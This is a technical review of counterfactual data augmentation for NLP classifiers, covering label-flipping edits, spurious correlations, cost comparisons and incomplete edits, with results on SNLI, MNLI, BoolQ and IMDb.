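Regression on the original data can't distinguish between the two kinds of feature. With one feature of each kind, and both means and variances equal to 1, it gives each feature a weight of ⅓. Regression on the causal feature alone would give that feature a weight of ½.

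An edit shifts the features of a text and reverses its label. Joshi and He leave *x*ₛ alone and look for the shift in *x*ᵣ that makes the edited text most typical of its new class. For a positive text, this shift is −2*μ*ᵣ, which moves it from the average for positive texts, *μ*ᵣ, to the average for negative texts, −*μ*ᵣ. Negative texts move the same distance in the opposite direction.

In the combined set of originals and edits, the causal features have the same relation to the label as before. The correlation of each spurious feature with the label cancels, and so does its correlation with the causal features. The regression weights become

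[*Σ*ᵣ⁻¹*μ*ᵣ, 0],

where *Σ*ᵣ is the covariance matrix of the causal features, which records how they vary individually and together. These are exactly the weights of a regression that ignores the spurious features. In the example with two features, they change from (⅓, ⅓) to (½, 0). The editor doesn't need to know which features are spurious, as long as the edit leaves them alone.

The ideal edit moves a text well past the boundary between the classes. Suppose the edits in the same example move each text only half as far, to the midpoint between the classes, but still reverse the label. The weights are then about (0.36, −0.09), so the regression uses the spurious feature backwards. This happens because a text near the midpoint is often one of these weak edits, and its spurious feature still matches its old label rather than its new one. In a review, such an edit might replace "one of the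 worst" with "fairly ordinary" and label the result positive.

### How often the label should change

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) reject the distinction between causal and spurious words. They argue that no single word should predict the label if a task requires understanding language. Even "amazing" occurs in sarcastic and negated sentences, and a competent reader relies on how words combine. In a *competency problem* with two labels, each label therefore has probability ½ given any single word.

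Real datasets fall short of this because people write and select texts in biased ways. Gardner and colleagues model this bias as a sampling process. A person draws a text from an unbiased source. If the text contains a certain word but has the less expected label, the person rejects it with probability *r* and draws again. Among the remaining texts with that word, the fraction with the expected label is 1/(2 − *r*). A rejection probability of 0.75 gives 80%, the figure for "horror" in the worked example.

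Collecting more data in the same way makes this bias easier to detect but does not remove it. If 52% of the texts containing a word have one label, that share is 0.4 standard errors from an even split after 100 texts, but 4 standard errors after 10,000.

Gardner and colleagues then ask when editing would remove the correlation. Their editor draws a text from the biased data, changes it, and assigns a label to the result by hand, which may be the same label as before. Among edited texts that contain a given word, let *s* be the probability that the edit changed the label, and *e* the probability that the editor inserted the word. They call *s* the *edit sensitivity*. The fraction of these texts with the expected label is

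[1 − *r*(*s* − *es* + *e*/2)] / (2 − *r*).

This equals ½ in only three cases: the original data had no bias (*r* = 0), the editor inserted the word every time it occurs (*e* = 1), or half of the edits changed the label (*s* = ½). Only the last condition is practical, because unbiased data need no repair and inserting every word into every text that lacks it would produce nonsense.

Label-flipping edits seem to violate it, because they change the label every time. For "horror", with *r* = 0.75, *s* = 1 and *e* = 0, the formula gives 20% for the edited texts alone, which is the reversed correlation in the revised reviews. To apply the formula to originals and counterfactuals combined, we can treat each original as an edit that changes nothing. With one counterfactual per original, half of these "edits" change the label, so *s* is ½ and the formula gives 50%. For a word that the editors leave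 alone, *s* is the share of counterfactuals in the combined set. With four counterfactuals per original in a task with two labels, *s* would be 0.8 and the formula would give 32%, so the correlation would be reversed.

Gardner and colleagues compared this with existing sets of edits to IMDb reviews and to BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs. In BoolQ, the median edit sensitivity across words was 0.429. Many words in the original questions correlated significantly with "yes", but almost none did in the edited ones. In IMDb, the edit sensitivity was 1.00, and the edited reviews had about as many correlated words as the originals. Both results agree with the formula.

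The proof assumes that words are independent of one another, and that whether an edit changes the label is independent of which words it changes. Gardner and colleagues say that no human editing of language can meet these assumptions, and they offer the result as a guideline for monitoring a dataset. Label-flipping edits deliberately break the second assumption. Editors delete "awful" because they are changing the label, so the word remains a perfect sign of a negative review in the combined set. Kaushik and colleagues intend this, but Gardner and colleagues consider it another shortcut. They accept that a word like "amazing" helps classify reviews accurately, but they object to the shortcut if the classifier is supposed to understand how a review expresses its verdict. For example, a classifier that relies on "awful" could misread a review that calls a film "anything but awful".

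They also suggest a benefit of edits that is unrelated to correlations. In a random sample of texts, hardly any two differ by only one word, so a classifier whose predictions seldom change in response to small edits could fit the sample well. Many training methods favour such simple rules. Each label-flipping pair excludes some of them, because it contains two nearly identical texts with different labels. This intuition is unproven, and Gardner and colleagues note that there is no precise measure of sensitivity for a sample of natural text.

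### Rewriting the spurious feature instead

The strongest formal guarantee is for the opposite kind of edit, which changes the spurious feature and keeps the label. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, studied clinical notes. Hospitals often send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a classifier may use a caregiver's writing style to predict a patient's condition. The relation between style and condition may be different at another hospital.

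The theory assumes that a note contains all the relevant information about the condition in a form that style doesn't affect, and that only the relation between caregivers and conditions changes between hospitals. Under these assumptions, the best classifier for a hypothetical balanced hospital, where every caregiver is equally likely to see every kind of patient, has the same error rate at every other hospital. No classifier has a lower worst-case error rate across hospitals.

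To train for the balanced hospital, one would need each note as each of the *K* caregivers would have written it. Feder and colleagues average the loss ℓ of a classifier *h* over all these versions, with the label unchanged:

(1/*nK*) Σᵢ Σ𝒸 ℓ(*h*(*x*ᵢ(*c*)), *y*ᵢ),

where *n* is the number of notes and *x*ᵢ(*c*) is note *i* in the style of caregiver *c*. If the rewritten notes are exact, the expected value of this average equals the expected loss at the balanced hospital.

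For inexact rewrites, they prove an upper bound on the classifier's error at the balanced hospital. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, it is no larger than the sum of four terms:

- the error on the augmented training data;
- √(log(1/*δ*)/*n*), which shrinks as the number of notes grows;
- the average distance between the distributions of rewritten notes and of notes the caregivers would really have written;
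- the extra error, at the balanced hospital, of the classifier that is best for the augmented data.

More notes do not reduce the last two terms, but better rewriting does, and with exact rewrites both are zero.

A simpler remedy is to leave the texts unchanged and give more weight to rare combinations of genre and label. In the worked example, each of the 20 positive horror reviews would count four times as much as each of the 80 negative ones. This works with unlimited data, but in a small dataset the result depends heavily on those 20 reviews. The error bound for reweighting gets worse as the spurious feature and the label become more strongly correlated, a problem that exact rewriting avoids.

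Feder and colleagues tested this on restaurant reviews, using a sample in which mentioning food correlated with the overall rating. A logistic regression trained on the original reviews was 64% accurate when the correlation changed between training and testing. Reweighting raised this to 68%, and adding reviews that a language model had rewritten to mention food more or less often raised it to 75%. Adding examples that the language model generated without this guidance lowered accuracy to 62%. In simulated data, worse rewrites reduced accuracy most when the spurious correlation was strong, but reweighting did better only when the rewrites were very poor.

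This approach requires someone to name the spurious feature, such as a caregiver's style, in advance. As with a gender swap, the label stays correct even if the rewrite is poor, so the guarantee doesn't apply to edits that flip the label.

### What the editor has to get right

For label-flipping edits, the results above depend on three premises.

1. The new label is right. Joshi and He reverse the label of every edited text, and their ideal shift moves the text far enough to deserve it.
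2. The edit changes every causal feature. Joshi and He state this assumption explicitly, because a causal feature that stays the same in both copies looks just like a spurious one to the regression.
3. The edit changes no spurious feature. If romance vocabulary changes along with the praise, it no longer cancels within the pair.

In 2019, Kaushik and colleagues told their editors to make the text fit the target label and to avoid unnecessary changes, which covers the first and third premises. They did not ask the editors to change every causal feature, and their request for minimal edits discouraged it. If changing one adjective is enough to make a review positive, an editor who follows the instructions will leave the reviewer's other complaints in place.

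## Are counterfactuals better than the same amount of ordinary data?

The theory compares a classifier trained on originals and counterfactuals with one trained on the originals alone. But anyone with a budget has to decide whether to spend it on counterfactual edits or on more ordinary examples.

The 2019 experiments on NLI show how much the choice of comparison matters. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on about 1,670 SNLI pairs, on those pairs plus their 6,664 counterfactuals, and on a set of ordinary data as large as the second set.

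| Training set | Original pairs | Revised premise | Revised hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| The same originals plus counterfactuals (8,300) | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

*BERT's accuracy in percent on three kinds of SNLI test pair.*

Adding the counterfactuals to BERT's 1,670 original training pairs raised its score on original test pairs by 1.3 points, while adding the same number of ordinary pairs raised it by 5.6. On test pairs with a revised premise, the counterfactuals raised the score by 24.9 points and the ordinary pairs by 4.9. But crowd workers wrote the revised test pairs under the same instructions as the training counterfactuals, so each training set has an advantage on its own kind of test, and pairs from another source would make a fairer one.

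### The equal-size test on MNLI

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) made this comparison in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa-base, the smaller version of RoBERTa, on the same 8,300 originals and counterfactuals, on the 1,700 originals alone, and on five random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. They trained it 20 times on each training set, with different settings and random seeds, and compared the median scores. The main test was out-of-domain, on MNLI.

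Adding the counterfactuals to the 1,700 originals improved RoBERTa's performance on MNLI, but training on 8,300 ordinary pairs worked at least as well. The counterfactuals were still worth using for someone who already had them.

Huang and colleagues also tested the models on two collections of harder examples, which cover things such as antonyms, numerical reasoning, spelling errors and logic. In most categories, the model trained with counterfactuals again did about as well as the one trained on the same amount of ordinary data. But it did worse than both other models, including the one trained on a fifth as much data, on a test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. The phrase is always true, so the correct label stays the same, but a classifier that treats negation as a sign of contradiction will make mistakes. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened a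 link between negation and contradiction that the original examples already had.

Joshi and He found the same weakness in their own equal-size comparison. On this test, RoBERTa scored 49.6% after training with counterfactuals and 57.5% after training on ordinary pairs. The added phrase is artificial, but the gap was nearly as large on natural MNLI pairs that have a negation word in the hypothesis and are not contradictions. On those pairs, RoBERTa scored 55.7% after training with counterfactuals and 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs.

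### Less variety per example

Minimal edits repeat most of the original text, so a set of them contains less varied language than an ordinary set of the same size. Huang and colleagues counted the distinct words and word sequences in each training set.

| Training set | Distinct words | Distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 3,500 | 21,500 |
| Originals plus counterfactuals (8,300) | 4,800 | 42,500 |
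| 8,300 ordinary pairs | 6,200 | 60,200 |

By these counts, each counterfactual added about three new four-word sequences, while an additional ordinary pair would have added nearly six. The augmented set also covers only about 1,670 scenes, with five versions of each, whereas nearly every pair in a random sample of SNLI describes a different scene.

This would explain why the counterfactuals worked better than the originals alone but no better than the ordinary set. Three training sets aren't enough to establish it, though, because the number of sequences also rises with the amount of data.

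An experiment on how to collect NLI data gives some further support. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, had annotators produce five training sets of 8,500 pairs each. For one set, the annotators wrote hypotheses from scratch, as in MNLI. For another, they edited a copy of the premise to fit the label. Editing removed clues to the label from the hypotheses. A RoBERTa model that saw only the hypothesis got 40.4% of the labels right on the edited set, compared with 57.9% on the set written from scratch. But the edited data were less useful as preparation for other tasks. RoBERTa trained first on the edited set and then on each of eight other language tasks averaged 69.6, compared with 72.2 for the set written from scratch. Bowman and colleagues think the creativity of open-ended writing helps, and that the clues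 it leaves are a tolerable side effect.

These annotators wrote new examples from a given sentence instead of flipping the labels of existing ones, so the result is indirect evidence about counterfactuals. It does show that a dataset can have fewer spurious features and still be worse training data.

### What an edit costs

An equal-size comparison is unfair to counterfactuals if an edit is much cheaper than a new example. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) included price in their experiment in *More Bang for Your Buck*. They started with about 4,000 of BoolQ's yes-or-no questions. Crowd workers changed a few words of a question to reverse the answer, and other workers then answered the edited questions to determine the labels. This produced about 17,000 questions, grouped into clusters of one original and its edits.

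Let *r* be the cost of an edit divided by the cost of a new question. A cluster of *c* questions then costs 1 + (*c* − 1)*r*, in units of one new question, and a budget *b* buys

*N* = *cb* / (1 + (*c* − 1)*r*)

questions. With a budget of 1,500 and clusters of four, that is 1,500 questions if edits cost as much as new questions (*r* = 1), about 2,140 if *r* is 0.6, and 3,000 if *r* is one third.

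Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on sets of this kind and tested it on original BoolQ questions, on 339 BoolQ questions that experts had edited, and on 260 yes-or-no questions from another dataset, MultiRC. When every question cost the same, using 3,700 training questions in clusters of up to four instead of 3,700 independent ones made no difference on two of the three test sets. When edits were free, larger clusters meant more data, and accuracy rose with cluster size.

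Between those extremes, the clusters were better value for money at a ratio of about 0.6 or below. The gains there were 9% on the expert edits and 4.5% on MultiRC according to the paper's abstract, but 3–5% according to the caption of its graph. The test sets are also small. For an accuracy near 70% on 260 questions, the standard error is about 2.8 points, so a gain of 4.5 points could be due to chance. The workers also kept editing until a trained RoBERTa model had low confidence in its answer, so some of the benefit may come from harder questions rather than from the pairing.

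Khashabi and colleagues estimated the real cost ratio at 0.33. They paid $0.20 per edited question and, not knowing what BoolQ had cost, assumed that writing a new question typically costs $0.60. If a new question cost less than about $0.33, the ratio would be above 0.6 and the advantage would be in doubt.

For NLI, the available timings suggest that editing saves little or no time. Annotators took three to four minutes per prompt whether or not the boxes were pre-filled, although Bowman and colleagues had expected pre-filling to speed up the work. Huang and colleagues rely on this finding to conclude that there is "no obvious value" in paying crowd workers for counterfactual training data under current methods.

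Label-flipping edits may even take longer and cost more than new examples. Annotators in Bowman and colleagues' baseline wrote three new pairs per prompt, at 60 to 80 seconds per pair, while Kaushik and colleagues' workers needed about four minutes per revised sentence in pilot runs. The comparison is rough because the first group were 19 professional annotators who received regular feedback and the second were recruited on Mechanical Turk. Kaushik and colleagues also paid $0.45 for three checks of each $0.65 revision, whereas Bowman and colleagues skipped second checks and spent the time on more examples.

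### Does better pretraining remove the need?

Both negative results on MNLI came from RoBERTa, which learned from much more text than BERT before anyone trained it on a task. Joshi and He ran the equal-size comparison with both models. They report accuracy on MNLI, with standard deviations over five runs:

| Training set | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 59.7 (0.3) | 73.8 (1.2) |
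| With counterfactuals | 60.2 (1.0) | 70.0 (1.1) |

BERT's half-point gain with counterfactuals is within the variation between runs, while RoBERTa lost 3.8 points. Changing the pretrained model changed the score by 14 points with ordinary pairs and 10 with counterfactuals, far more than changing the data did.

Joshi and He's explanation is that ordinary data already contain a few examples that break each spurious correlation, such as positive reviews of horror films. They cite evidence that larger pretrained models learn more from such rare examples. If so, ordinary data can teach a strong model much of what the edits were meant to teach, which leaves little benefit to offset the loss of variety.

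The sentiment results only partly fit this. In the 2019 experiments, with equal amounts of data, counterfactuals raised average out-of-domain accuracy across three sources by 12.8 points for the LSTM and 4.3 for BERT. But the SVM, which has no pretraining, gained only 4.5.

Pretraining did not make these models robust either. RoBERTa trained on the original BoolQ questions scored 86.1% on BoolQ's own test set, close to the 89.0% that people scored, but only 68.7% on the edited questions, where people scored 89.4%. Adding edited questions to its training data raised its score on the edited test questions to 81.1% and lowered its score on the original test set by 0.6 points. The negation results show a different problem, in which RoBERTa learned a spurious correlation that the edits had strengthened, despite its pretraining. RoBERTa dates from 2019, and two models on one task are a weak basis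 for predictions about the far larger language models of 2026.

### Why sentiment looks better

For sentiment classification, counterfactuals have fairly consistently worked better than the same amount of ordinary data. They did better in 14 of 15 out-of-domain comparisons in the 2019 experiments, and in all 12 when *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* repeated the test with a slightly different set of models. Sen and colleagues also kept the training set size fixed, and found that counterfactuals improved out-of-domain performance on sexism and hate speech as well as sentiment.

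One reason may be that the tasks differ. Words like "awful" and "great" express a verdict on a film, a restaurant or a product, so a sentiment classifier that has learned to rely on them can use them in other domains. Inference between sentences draws on many kinds of knowledge, so a narrow set of examples leaves more of it out.

The two comparisons also differ in their share of counterfactuals, which is 50% in the sentiment set and 80% in the NLI set, so half of the 3,414 reviews are independent texts, compared with one in five NLI pairs. This difference could explain some of the gap between the tasks, but the published comparisons don't separate the two explanations.

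For sentiment, matching ordinary data to counterfactuals by cost is a harder test of the counterfactuals than matching by size. Kaushik and colleagues had to pay for every revised review, while IMDb has thousands of reviews that are already labeled. BERT trained on 19,000 original reviews scored 93.2% on original reviews and 88.3% on revised ones. Trained on a combined 3,414 originals and counterfactuals, it scored 88.5% on original reviews and 95.1% on revised ones. Kaushik and colleagues' out-of-domain comparison used 3,414 reviews on each side, so it doesn't show whether the counterfactuals would also have beaten the larger, cheaper set on Amazon or Yelp.

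### Scarce data and machine-written edits

Sometimes more ordinary data aren't available. A language may have few speakers online, or a company may have only a few hundred real complaints from its users. Khashabi and colleagues consider such cases an important use of their method. Clusters did about as well as independent questions on two of their three test sets, so editing the few real examples could be nearly as good as having many more of them.

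Programs can also write the edits, which costs less but can reduce quality. *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* tested four style-transfer systems, which rewrite positive reviews as negative ones and vice versa. Classifiers trained on the originals and these rewrites beat classifiers trained on an equal number of ordinary reviews in only 8 of 48 out-of-domain comparisons, and never on Amazon reviews.

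Later generators compared better with human editors. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) let a language model make more than minimal edits to each film review, which gives more varied text. In some settings, training on these looser counterfactuals worked better than training on human-written ones. In *CREST* (2023), a small set of machine-written counterfactuals, equal to 4% of the IMDb data and filtered for validity, improved accuracy on every out-of-domain test set, and by more than the human edits did. Both papers' results compare machine-written counterfactuals with human-written ones, so they don't show that either kind beats ordinary reviews.

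Cheap generation also changes the equal-cost comparison, because a program that can edit questions can also write new ones. *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney, 2021) compares counterfactual questions with ordinary generated ones. Its system takes a question, finds passages that a question-answering model confuses with the right one, writes new questions that those passages answer, and keeps the one closest in wording to the original. The ordinary questions are about random Wikipedia passages.

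Paranjape and colleagues trained T5, a pretrained language model, to find the answer to a question in a passage. They used 90,000 human-written questions, either alone or with 90,000 machine-written ones, which were either counterfactual or ordinary. On biomedical questions, T5 matched the correct answer exactly 42.9% of the time with the counterfactuals, 32.6% with the ordinary machine-written questions, and 35.9% with the human-written questions alone. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the figures were 79.9%, 74.3% and 80.3%. The counterfactuals were clearly better than the ordinary machine-written questions, but on SQuAD the model did as well without either.

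They also tested a mix of human questions and machine-written counterfactuals in the biomedical domain, where labelled data are scarce. They compared this combined set with 1,000 human questions alone and with 2,000 human questions, the same number as in the combined set.

| Biomedical training data | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human questions | 23.7 | 42.9 |
| 1,000 human questions plus 1,000 counterfactuals | 26.8 | 44.6 |
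| 2,000 human questions | 25.8 | 45.9 |

F1 gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. Adding the counterfactuals to the first 1,000 human questions improved both scores. Compared with adding another 1,000 human questions, it scored one point higher on exact matches and about one point lower on F1. The counterfactuals did slightly worse with half as much data, where 500 human questions and 500 counterfactuals scored 23.0 on exact matches, against 23.7 for 1,000 human questions. Nearly matching the second 1,000 human questions is a good result for someone who can't get them.

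## When edits change only some of the features that matter

A correctly labeled counterfactual can still make a classifier worse. The cancellation that removes "horror" applies to every feature the editor leaves unchanged, and some of those can be causal features. *Incomplete edits* are correct counterfactuals that together change only some of the causal features.

### Two children and a pizza

Joshi and He illustrate the problem with an NLI pair. In the premise, a lady stands next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. This entails the hypothesis, "The two children near the lady are eating something". An editor makes a minimal edit, changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis, which makes contradiction the correct label.

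Suppose a Naive Bayes classifier trains on these two examples. It weights each word by how much more often the word occurs with one label than with another. "Two", "children" and "lady" occur once with each label, so they get no weight, and only the verbs affect its predictions. Another editor could have made the hypothesis a contradiction by changing "two" to "three", but the classifier would label that version an entailment because it still contains "eating".

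A classifier trained on ordinary pairs might learn to compare the numbers in the two sentences. If every edit changes the verb, matching numbers appear as often with contradiction as with entailment and look like a spurious feature. Numbers still help somewhat in predicting NLI labels, because a pair with mismatched numbers can't become an entailment until an editor fixes the number. The label of a film review depends on the balance of praise and complaints. An editor can therefore reverse the verdict and leave "the acting is wooden" in both versions, so that the complaint occurs under both labels.

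*PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that logistic regression also tends to put more weight on edited features and less on unedited ones, whether spurious or causal.

### When incomplete edits are worse than none

Incomplete edits remove the spurious features along with some causal ones, so they can help or hurt overall. Joshi and He's Proposition 1 gives a condition for harm in the linear model they used to derive the ideal edit. It splits the causal features into an edited group *x*ₑ and an unedited group *x*ᵤ, and assumes the following:

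- The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
- Given the label, the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The means of *x*ₑ, *x*ᵤ and the spurious features *x*ₛ are *yμ*ₑ, *yμ*ᵤ and *yμ*ₛ.
- The causal and spurious signals are equally strong: ‖*μ*ₑ‖² + ‖*μ*ᵤ‖² = 1 and ‖*μ*ₛ‖² = 1.
- Each edit moves *x*ₑ to the average of the opposite class and changes nothing else.
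- The regression has unlimited training data.
- In the test data, *x*ₛ has mean 0 and variance 1 and is unrelated to the label.

Let *m* = ‖*μ*ₑ‖², the part of the causal signal that the edits cover. If they cover everything, *m* is 1. The regression weights on (*x*ₑ, *x*ᵤ, *x*ₛ) are then

- causal features only: (*μ*ₑ/2, *μ*ᵤ/2, 0);
- original data: (*μ*ₑ/3, *μ*ᵤ/3, *μ*ₛ/3);
- originals plus incomplete edits: (*μ*ₑ/(1 + *m*), 0, 0).

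Joshi and He treat the first rule as the ideal and define a classifier's error as the average squared difference between its score and the ideal score. Without augmentation, this difference is (*A* + *B*)/6 − *C*/3, where *A* = *μ*ₑ·*x*ₑ, *B* = *μ*ᵤ·*x*ᵤ and *C* = *μ*ₛ·*x*ₛ. On the test data, (*A* + *B*)² averages 2 and *C*² averages 1, so the error is 2/36 + 1/9 = 1/6.

With incomplete edits, the difference is (*A* + *B*)/2 − *A*/(1 + *m*). Here *A*² averages *m*(1 + *m*) and *AB* averages *m*(1 − *m*), so *A*(*A* + *B*) averages 2*m*. The error is

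½ − 2*m*/(1 + *m*) + *m*/(1 + *m*) = (1 − *m*) / (2(1 + *m*)).

This is larger than 1/6 when *m* is below ½. Under these assumptions, incomplete edits are worse than no edits if they cover less than half of the causal signal.

Joshi and He give a different threshold, (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767, because their appendix sets the average of *AB* to zero. The edited and unedited features are independent once the label is known, but both tend to be positive in positive texts and negative in negative ones, so they are correlated across the test set. Leaving out this correlation gives an error of ½ + *m*/(1 + *m*) − *m*, which is too large for every *m* between 0 and 1. Their main conclusion, that correct but incomplete edits can do harm, still holds. But the edits help when *m* is between 0.5 and 0.767, although their published proposition implies that they do harm in that range.

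Classification accuracy gives the same threshold. A classifier that uses only the edited features is right with probability Φ(√*m*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A classifier trained on the originals is right with probability Φ(1/√2), or 76.0%.

| Training data | Error | Error by the printed formula | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.167 | 0.167 | 76.0% |
| Edits cover *m* = 0.25 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 69.1% |
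| Edits cover *m* = 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 76.0% |
| Edits cover *m* = 0.75 | 0.071 | 0.179 | 80.7% |
| Edits cover *m* = 1 | 0 | 0 | 84.1% |

*Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses another linear method to derive a formula that implies the same threshold. When causal and spurious signals are equally strong, the cosine of the angle between a classifier's weights and the ideal weights is 1/√2 for a classifier trained on the original data and √*m* for one trained on the augmented data. The two are equal at *m* = ½.

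Their formula also covers spurious signals of other strengths. If ‖*μ*ₛ‖² = *s* and the causal signal still has strength 1, the threshold is 1/(1 + *s*). Edits must therefore cover more than a fifth of the causal signal to help when the shortcut is strong (*s* = 4), and more than four fifths when it is weak (*s* = 0.25).

The threshold also depends on the test data. If the spurious relation reverses and the two signals are equally strong, the classifier trained on originals drops to 50% accuracy, and any correct edits are better than none. If the relation stays as it was in training, that classifier reaches 92.1% accuracy and beats even one trained with complete edits.

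Fan and colleagues call the neglect of unedited causal features "myopia". They expect it to be worse in NLI than in sentiment analysis, which has fewer causal features for the edits to miss. But they acknowledge that their assumptions are idealised, and nobody has measured *m* in real text.

Fan and colleagues also looked at the mistakes of a RoBERTa sentiment classifier on sentences from film reviews. After training with counterfactuals, it tended to fail on sentences with a complex structure. One positive example begins "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". The classifier trained on originals labelled it positive with a probability of 0.99, while the one trained with counterfactuals labelled it negative with a probability of 0.52. They argue that the classifier learns to neglect sentence structure because editors mostly change words and seldom the structure.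 They chose the published examples to illustrate this point, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

### Training on one kind of edit

Joshi and He tested the idea on the human edits for SNLI and BoolQ. They couldn't observe causal features directly, so they sorted the edits into types by form and checked whether a model trained on one type could handle the others.

| Edit type | What changes | SNLI examples | BoolQ examples |
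|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | a word such as "not" | 200 | 683 |
| Quantifier | a number or quantity word | 344 | 414 |
| Lexical | a few words, each replaced by the same part of speech | 1,568 | 1,737 |
| Insertion | new words only | 1,462 | 536 |
| Deletion | removed words only | 562 | 44 |
| Resemantic | a phrase, with the rest of the sentence's grammar intact | 2,760 | 1,866 |

*Training examples of each type, including the originals.*

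In SNLI, the three most common types of edit account for 84% of these examples. Changing "swimming" to "running" is a lexical edit, and changing "saw" to "had just met" is a resemantic one.

Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on 700 original SNLI examples and 700 counterfactuals of a single type. They trained the baseline on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. Each test set contained original examples and their counterfactuals of one type.

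| Training data | Lexical | Insertion | Resemantic | Quantifier | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Resemantic edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

*RoBERTa's accuracy in percent, averaged over five random seeds. Columns are test sets.*

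Training on insertions gave 79.3% accuracy on insertions but 67.8% on lexical edits, 7.4 points lower than training on ordinary data. An insertion often adds a detail that the premise doesn't mention, such as "tall" in "The tall man is digging the ground". A model could do well on insertions by checking for extra details, but this doesn't help with a lexical edit that changes "swimming" to "running".

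The model trained on resemantic edits did better than the baseline on lexical edits, insertions and deletions. Joshi and He attribute this to the breadth of the category, since replacing any phrase includes much of what the other types do. But the model did slightly worse than the baseline on the remaining types, including resemantic edits.

They repeated the experiment with five different samples of the training data, and this changes part of the picture.

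| Training data | Lexical | Insertion | Resemantic | Quantifier | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical edits | +6.8 | +2.7 | +1.1 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +3.4 |
| Insertions | −4.0 | +7.6 | −2.1 | −1.0 | −9.0 | +5.2 |
| Resemantic edits | +2.2 | +5.2 | +1.6 | +1.7 | +0.5 | +6.8 |

*Difference in percentage points from ordinary pairs, averaged over five samples.*

On average over these samples, lexical edits helped with every type, including the five they had hurt in the first experiment. Only insertions still hurt. The largest loss was nine points on negation, or about seven of the 80 test examples. The evidence for harm therefore comes mainly from one narrow type of edit, though every type of edit helped least or hurt most on a type other than its own.

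The harm also nearly vanished when single-type edits made up a tenth of a 7,000-example training set. The model trained with insertions then scored 80.4% on lexical edits, compared with 79.9% for the baseline. Joshi and He attribute this to the many ordinary examples keeping the model from overfitting to one type of edit.

In the BoolQ experiment, counterfactuals replaced 683 of 9,427 training questions, or about 7%.

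| Training data | Lexical | Negation | Resemantic | Quantifier | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 65.8 | 62.6 | 69.0 | 61.0 | 57.1 |
| Lexical edits | 77.4 | 64.3 | 80.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 |
| Negation edits | 63.2 | 72.9 | 66.7 | 61.8 | 65.4 |
| Resemantic edits | 72.3 | 64.9 | 75.6 | 70.0 | 64.9 |

*RoBERTa's accuracy in percent on edited BoolQ questions and their originals.*

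The two broad types of edit again transferred well, and lexical edits even worked better on resemantic questions than resemantic edits did. Negation edits raised accuracy by 10.3 points on negation and 8.3 on insertions, but lowered it by 2.6 points on lexical edits and 2.2 on resemantic ones.

### More types of edit

If incomplete coverage is the problem, a more varied set of edits should work better at the same size. Joshi and He started with insertions and added one type of edit at a time, keeping the SNLI training set at 1,400 examples. Accuracy on MNLI rose as they added types, and with all six it was higher than with ordinary data. But insertions transferred worst, so replacing some of them with almost any other type might have helped. Starting from resemantic edits would have been a stricter test of variety.

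Joshi and He also varied the size of the training set. On MNLI, counterfactuals worked better than an equal number of ordinary pairs below about 2,000 examples, but worse above that. This fits the null result of Huang and colleagues, who used the full 8,300. Joshi and He suspect that additional edits mostly repeat the same few types, while additional ordinary pairs keep adding new features. On BoolQ, adding more counterfactuals lowered out-of-domain scores.

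Qiu and colleagues increased the number of counterfactuals per SNLI original from one to four, and performance kept improving up to the full set. T5's average score on five out-of-domain tests rose from 58.6% to 64.5%, which they attribute to diversity. But the training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 examples, and their training method included an extra objective designed to make the model use unedited features.

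### How editors' habits become new shortcuts

Editors who keep making the same change can also create a spurious feature. The easiest way to contradict a sentence is often to negate it. Suppose 20 original hypotheses contain "not" and 12 of them, or 60%, are contradictions. If editors write another 30 hypotheses with "not", of which 27 are contradictions, the share rises to 39 out of 50, or 78%. "Not" is now a better shortcut for predicting contradiction, even though every label is right.

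Joshi and He found this pattern in the 2019 NLI data. Contradiction was already the most common label among hypotheses with "no", "not" or "n't", and the counterfactuals made it even more common. This would explain why RoBERTa lost nearly 8 points on the negation stress test in their equal-size comparison.

Qiu and colleagues found the same drop in three models, again with equal amounts of training data. The third model, Sentence-BERT, is a version of BERT for comparing sentences.

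| Model | Negation test: ordinary data | Negation test: with counterfactuals | Word-overlap test: ordinary data | Word-overlap test: with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 41.0 | 35.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| RoBERTa | 52.5 | 45.8 | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| Sentence-BERT | 45.2 | 35.1 | 48.3 | 54.9 |

*Accuracy in percent, averaged over seven runs.*

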